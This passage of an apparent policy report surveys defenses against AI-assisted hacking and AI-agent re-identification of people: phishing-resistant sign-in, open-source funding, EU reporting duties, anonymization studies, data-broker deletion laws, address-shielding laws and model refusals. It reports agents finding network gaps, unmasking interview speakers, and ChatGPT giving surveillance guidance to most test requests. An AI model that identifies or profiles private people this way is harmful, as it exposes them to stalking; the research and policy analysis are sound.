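But the best reply to TrustedSec's argument is its own observation that almost no company has a single complete barrier. Most have what the consultancy calls a patchwork, built up over fifteen years, with exceptions for old equipment and protections set to record attacks but never block them. An agent can search for the gaps with little effort, as the two OpenAI models did in AISI's better-defended network.

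Gaps like these also occur in well-known software. Ticong (2026), in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code*, reports that Claude found protections that had stopped working without warning in some of 25 open-source projects. This led to fixes in OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to log in to servers remotely. Defenders can therefore use the same persistence as attackers to check that their protections work. A company also has an advantage because it can give its agent the complete network plan, while an attacker's agent has to work it out from outside.

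No measurement of isolation is as good as Google's figures for memory safety, partly because every network is different. Isolation also inconveniences people who need to work across the divisions, which is one reason companies keep making exceptions.

### Sign-in that a fake website can't steal

A phishing message can persuade someone to type a password, and even a one-time code from a phone, into a fake website. A hardware security key or a *passkey*, its equivalent on a phone or laptop, signs in only to the web address where the user registered it. A fake site therefore gets nothing that would work on the real one, even if the user is fooled.

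In 2019, researchers from Google, New York University and the University of California, San Diego compared how well different sign-in checks protected Google accounts. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of mass phishing attacks and 76% of targeted ones. Security keys stopped every attack of both types in the study. People who choose to use security keys are probably more careful than average, so the comparison may overstate how much protection the keys themselves provide.

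In 2022, attackers sent the same kind of fake text message to employees at different companies, which allows a better comparison. At Twilio, a communications company, some employees entered their passwords, and the attackers reached customer data. At Cloudflare, three employees also entered their passwords, but the attackers couldn't get in because every login required a hardware key. Since employees at both companies made the same mistake, better judgment doesn't explain why the attack failed at Cloudflare.

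Phishing-resistant sign-in is therefore the strongest defense against the automated phishing that Heiding and colleagues tested. A better-written message would not have changed the outcome at Cloudflare. Security keys typically cost a few tens of dollars each, and passkeys usually cost nothing extra.

Security keys protect only the sign-in itself. Somebody who steals login tokens, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did, can use them without signing in. An attacker can also call the help desk, pretend to have lost the key and ask for a temporary password, so a company that grants such requests still has the weakness it had before it adopted keys.

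### Public money and government capacity

In *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*, published by the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, Quintin (2026) argues that PHP depends on a few volunteers and that corporations should contribute both money and staff. During Glasswing, some overloaded maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, which supports the emphasis on staff.

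It is much harder to show how many flaws a given amount of money would fix. A professional audit of important parts of PHP, funded by Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency in 2024, found 17 security problems. The two flaws that caused the October 2026 shutdown were already in PHP at the time, but the audit either missed them or didn't cover that code. One-off audits are therefore no substitute for paying people to maintain a project year after year, though nobody has tested the two against each other.

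Government agencies have a capacity problem too. The CVE catalogue depends largely on US government funding, and in April 2025 CISA extended the catalogue's main contract hours before it was due to expire. CISA also lost about a third of its staff that year, leaving fewer people to deal with the surge in CVEs. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led its vulnerability response branch, has since left, according to Hendrix and Faler.

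The US Congress has so far mostly heard warnings. At a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group described "a deluge of vulnerabilities", and Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, called for "a new path forward". In August, Cerkovnik objected to the dramatic names people were giving the surge. She argued that talking about a threat as though nobody could solve it makes it harder to act on.

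### Reporting duties and the risk to researchers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of software and connected devices. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and submit a final report no later than 14 days after a fix becomes available.

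The reporting duty applies only to flaws that attackers are already using. These are a tiny share of all flaws, which keeps the number of reports manageable. Early warnings could let other organizations protect themselves sooner, but the rule is too new for anyone to have measured whether they do.

Dozens of security experts objected in an open letter in 2023, while the law was still under negotiation. They warned that governments would hold a list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse or hackers could steal. The risk is greater now that a short description of a flaw may be enough for an AI agent to find it. Meeting a 24-hour deadline also takes up engineers' time when they need to write the patch.

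Most of the Act's other requirements begin in December 2027. Manufacturers will then generally have to provide security updates for at least five years, unless people are expected to use the product for less time. This could mean that fewer routers and baby monitors sold in future go without updates, but it won't help the ones already in people's homes.

Governments could also restrict who may use strong models to look for software flaws. The rule would help most when attackers have no comparable model of their own. Once attackers can download one, the rule mainly slows down people who obey it. A bank can have a lawyer apply for permission, but a volunteer who maintains a small software library may give up.

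Older laws against hacking created a similar problem, because a researcher who tests a system without permission can look like a criminal. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers, and the policy doesn't apply in other countries. A licensing rule for AI models would need a comparable exception that is granted quickly, since a maintainer with 30 days to fix a serious flaw can't wait three weeks for approval.

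## Evidence on measures that protect personal information

AOL released its users' search histories in August 2006 and took them off its website within days. By then, others had copied the file, and twenty years later Ko and colleagues could still identify some of the users from it. Nobody can make published information private again, so measures that protect personal information work best before anyone publishes it.

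### Rewriting text before release

Organizations that share interviews or medical notes usually use a program to mask names, dates and places. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, tested whether this masking still protects people from an agent with web search. They kept 53 of Anthropic's 1,250 interviews, those in which an agent had found the speaker or a small group that probably included the speaker. They anonymized these in several ways, then had three models try to identify the speakers again.

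The researchers also measured how useful each interview remained by counting how often a reader could still connect a fact about the speaker, such as an occupation, with something the speaker had said about using AI.

| Method | Still identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, dates and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite by a language model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 97% |
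| One rewrite by a language model, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87% |
| An earlier repeated-rewriting method | 10–12 | 66% |
| The researchers' own method, AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |
| Random word replacement, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

The detailed instructions protected people less than the minimal ones, probably because the detailed ones also told the model what to preserve. AURA first has an agent look for details that could identify the speaker. A language model then masks those passages and writes several replacements, and the program picks the version that reveals the least.

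Even the best result, 0 out of 53, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The three attackers were also weaker than the best models available by December 2026, and a public interview will remain available to later, stronger models.

Wen and Li got similar results from 143 of their artificial interviews whose speakers at least one model had already identified. Masking names lowered the average success rate of 12 set-ups only from 75% to 62%, and at least one set-up still identified the speaker in 85% of the interviews. An ordinary phrase that combines a job, a project and a period of time can identify one person without naming anyone.

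Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the success rate to 34%, although it changed fewer than 1% of characters. But false details can make an interview useless for research, and they might lead an attacker to somebody else. In the main experiment, when agents found a page about the right person but chose a different answer, they named a specific stranger 82% of the time.

Lermen and colleagues point out that the only effective protection for "anonymized" tables of data has generally been not to release them. They think the release of free text needs the same reconsideration, but acknowledge that this text makes online communities valuable. The home-brewing poster could have a model rewrite her next complaint about the bridge, and the model would probably remove any mention of the bridge. In CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online*, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews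 of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says that people who want a pseudonym "shouldn't all need to be experts" in avoiding a determined adversary.

### Why hospital letters came out much safer

*The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more encouraging result for *pseudonymization*, which replaces each name with a realistic invented one. Thirteen detection programs looked for names, and the researchers replaced anything that even one flagged. This method missed one of 2,800 mentions of a person in 400 German hospital discharge letters.

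The researchers then attacked the pseudonymized text. In the emails, an attacker who compared the words around each name could pick out the right person 72% of the time before pseudonymization and 0.9% of the time afterwards, or 3.9% if the attacker had trained on similar examples. When the researchers replaced only names that at least two programs had flagged, the names left in the emails rose from 152 to 1,816. Maier (2026) concludes in a blog post with the same title that pseudonymizing clinical text with enough detectors has become "very safe".

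This can be true even though masking names failed in the interviews, because the studies tested different attacks. Maier's attackers, who couldn't search the web, tried to work out which real name an invented one had replaced, to link documents by their wording, or to choose from a list of ten names. The agents in the interview studies could search for the work a speaker had described, so they didn't need to recover the masked name from the text.

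The texts also differ, in that a scientist's project usually has a published paper that an agent can find, but a patient's heart treatment is seldom described on a web page. Discharge letters describe most patients in similar words, and more than half of the patients appeared in only one letter. The linking attack therefore succeeded only 2.7% of the time on the original letters, and Maier and colleagues attribute the near-zero rates after protection more to the letters themselves than to the protection.

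They had also inserted the names into letters that someone else had already anonymized, so some revealing details may have been missing from the start. The letters still contained dates. If a letter said that a man's heart had stopped during a marathon on 3 May, and a local newspaper had reported it, an agent might match the two without his name.

The method therefore protects well against missed names in routine letters, but it also alters about 13% of the ordinary words. A psychiatrist's notes on a patient's career and family would probably resemble the interviews more than routine letters do, so the result may not carry over to them.

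### Paying somebody to remove records

A person can ask people-search sites to take down a profile, but each site has its own procedure. Several companies do this for a fee. Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* describes a 2023 test in which seven such services tried to remove 332 profiles of 28 volunteers from 13 sites. After four months, 35% of the profiles were gone. The worst service removed 4% and the best 68%. One that cost $20 a year did nearly as well as the best, which cost $249.

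For four other volunteers, the testers filled in the forms themselves and removed 70% of the profiles within a week. The samples were small, and the testers gave the services only basic details about each volunteer, which may have limited how many profiles the services removed.

Even if 70% of profiles disappear, people are less protected than that figure suggests, because a stalker needs only one remaining profile that shows the address. The volunteers had about 12 profiles each. If each profile had a 70% chance of disappearing, independently of the others, all 12 would disappear for only about one person in 70.

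In *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025), 71 people used four services for a month. The services reported removing an average of 48% of the records they found, ranging from 23% to 77% across services. But when 25 participants checked what three of the services had found, they recognized only 41% of the records as their own. They said 31% were wrong, and they were unsure about the rest, so some customers were apparently paying to have strangers' records removed.

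### California's single request

California's Delete Act lets residents make one deletion request to data brokers instead of hundreds. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), from the state's privacy agency, explains that a resident submits details such as a name and email address to DROP, a state website that turns them into scrambled codes. Brokers scramble their own records in the same way and look for matches. Since 1 August 2026, they have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days and delete the matching records, including any they acquire again later.

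Data brokers owe $200 a day for each deletion request they ignore, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Deletion obligations under DROP are here!* (2026). A broker that ignored 10,000 requests would owe $2 million a day. The organization, which co-sponsored the law, says no state other than California has a central deletion system. The fines it lists so far were for failing to register, and each was tens of thousands of dollars.

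Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a privacy app company's column, quotes the agency's November figures of more than 600,000 users and an average of over 200 deletions per user. That would be about 120 million deletions in under four months, far more than any paid service could plausibly have made for so many people. Those users are only about 1.5% of Californians.

The figures rely on what brokers report. An independent test of whether brokers comply would be better evidence, and The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked residents in June to help with one. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *ICYMI* (2026) gives some reason for suspicion, describing a broker, LocateSmarter, that allegedly demanded part of people's Social Security numbers before it would stop selling their data.

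A broker may also keep much of the information in a "deleted" record. Tobin points out that "deleted" covers only information the law doesn't exempt. California's privacy law generally doesn't count lawfully available government records as personal information, so a broker may be able to keep an address it took from a property register. If several people match a request, the broker only has to stop selling their data. An old email address or a misspelled name may prevent a match.

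The law also reaches only brokers that register, and 72% of the 2,024 brokers studied by He and colleagues weren't on any of the four state registers that existed at the time. It doesn't cover forums, local newspapers or relatives' photo albums, because they aren't brokers. The Delete Act makes it harder to look up someone whose name is known, but it would hardly slow an agent trying to find the home-brewing poster's name.

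From January 2027, a separate law will require ordinary businesses in California to delete information they obtained from others as well as information they collected from the customer. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) notes that a business may keep a list of people who asked for deletion, so that it doesn't add them to its records again.

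### Laws that hide addresses

In July 2020 a lawyer who had compiled a file on the federal judge Esther Salas went to her home in New Jersey, killed her son Daniel Anderl and wounded her husband. New Jersey then passed Daniel's Law, which lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies and websites stop disclosing their home addresses. Congress passed a narrower law for federal judges in 2022. A law limited to these professions would not have covered Melissa Hortman, a state legislator.

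Such laws forbid publishing true information, so they conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that Virginia could not punish Ostergren, the campaigner who had searched county websites for Social Security numbers, for posting officials' land records with the numbers visible. Virginia itself was putting the same records online. In 2017 a federal judge blocked California from using an address law against a blogger who had listed the homes of legislators who voted for gun control.

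The New Jersey law has done better in court. Charles Kratovil, a local journalist, discovered that New Brunswick's police director lived about two hours from the city and wanted to publish his street address as proof. New Jersey's Supreme Court ruled against Kratovil in 2025, reasoning that he could still report which town the director lived in, which was what mattered to the public. Two months later, a federal judge struck down West Virginia's version of the law.

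A shielding law also leaves many ways to find an address, such as a spouse's property record or a neighbour's photograph of a street party. Keeping the address out of the records in the first place works better. Many American states give victims of domestic violence a substitute address to use on official forms, so the forms contain no home address for a clerk to leak or a newspaper to print. This would help the woman who moved to another city to escape a violent partner more than any later deletion would.

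### Closing off pages

A website can limit how many pages a visitor may load, require an account, or keep its old posts out of search engines and archives. With a *rate limit* of 100 pages an hour, collecting 89,000 profiles would take 37 days, but an agent reading one person's posts would barely be delayed. Rate limits therefore protect better against mass identification than against somebody who has already singled out one person.

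Wen and Li's experiment gives a rough upper limit on what closing pages could achieve. They estimate that two of the strongest models would still make about half of their successful identifications if they could find nothing online, because the models had learned about those people during training. People the models had learned nothing about would gain more from closed pages.

Such restrictions have already hindered researchers and reporters. In 2023 Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data, and Reddit began charging for heavy use and cut off Pushshift, an archive that many academics relied on. In a survey that year by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, academics described more than 100 projects on X that they had cancelled, paused or changed. The platforms mainly wanted to be paid for their data, and companies that can pay still get it. BBC Eye's study of Russian vigilantes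 needed thousands of public posts, and a sign-in requirement would have hindered its reporters as much as it would hinder a stalker.

### Refusals by AI models

An AI company could instead train its models to refuse requests to identify or profile a private person. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) gave ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests between March and May 2026 and received substantive guidance for 33 of them. The requests covered much more than profiling individuals, and Hussain warns that the rates describe only this set of requests.

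Li and colleagues saw no refusals in the anonymization tests. When Lermen and colleagues' agent investigated 33 scientists, 22 attempts ended without a name, but that count includes both refusals and attempts in which the agent had no answer.

Wen and Li also tried instructing the models not to identify anyone. The average success rate fell from 75% to 22%, the largest reduction of any measure they tested. But refusals varied too much between models for anyone's safety to depend on them. One model named nobody in 143 interviews, while another named somebody in 139.

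These measures also hinder reporters and other legitimate investigators. Daniel Paleka told CyberScoop that he doesn't generally want AI to limit its users but considers this an exception, because "your freedom stops where the other person's freedom" begins.

### Restricting use or restricting collection

European data protection law, the GDPR, applies even to information that is already public. A company needs a legal ground to compile a profile of somebody, and usually has to tell that person within a month. The person can object, and has some protection against important decisions made entirely by a machine. But the law exempts purely personal activities, so it may not apply to a man who compiles a file on his former wife for his own use.

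Data protection law is difficult to enforce against a company based abroad. Clearview AI, an American company, collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service. Regulators in several European countries issued it fines, including one of €30.5 million in the Netherlands in 2024. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the law didn't apply to it.

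Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet. It also bans predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile of them. Neither ban covers an AI agent that reads forum posts to work out who wrote them.

In the United States, the main dispute is over government purchases of personal data. Under *Carpenter*, the police need a warrant to demand a person's long-term location records from a phone company, but agencies have bought similar data from brokers without one. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would forbid this. The House of Representatives passed it by 219 votes to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Montana adopted a state version in 2025.

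California requires data brokers to disclose each year whether they shared data with governments, police forces or developers of generative AI. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) says that some brokers have filed incorrect answers, which carry a penalty of $200 a day. Neither disclosure nor a ban on purchases would stop an agency from running its own AI agent on public web pages.

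Most of these rules restrict what people do with information. In 2014 President Obama's scientific advisers recommended that privacy policy focus on the use of information rather than its collection. AI agents strengthen part of their argument, because an agent can draw a sensitive conclusion from facts that were harmless when someone collected them. A rule about collection would therefore have to cover almost everything. To keep court records from a stalker, it would also have to keep them from a tenant who wants to know about a landlord.

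Rules on how personal data may be used are hard to enforce because use is mostly invisible, and a thief who has stolen a database will not follow them. A limit on collection works without anyone having to detect misuse. After Google moved location histories onto users' own phones, it no longer had a central store that police could search or a criminal could steal.

Collection limits therefore make most sense for data with little public value, such as a phone's movements. The public has good reasons to read court files and property registers, so restricting use is better for those, at least when the user is an employer, an insurer or a government agency that has to explain its decisions. Private individuals don't have to explain theirs, so restricting use protects less against them. If the home-brewing poster's former husband has an AI agent find her, the restriction most likely to apply to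 him is the law against stalking, and the police probably won't enforce it until he has turned up at her door.
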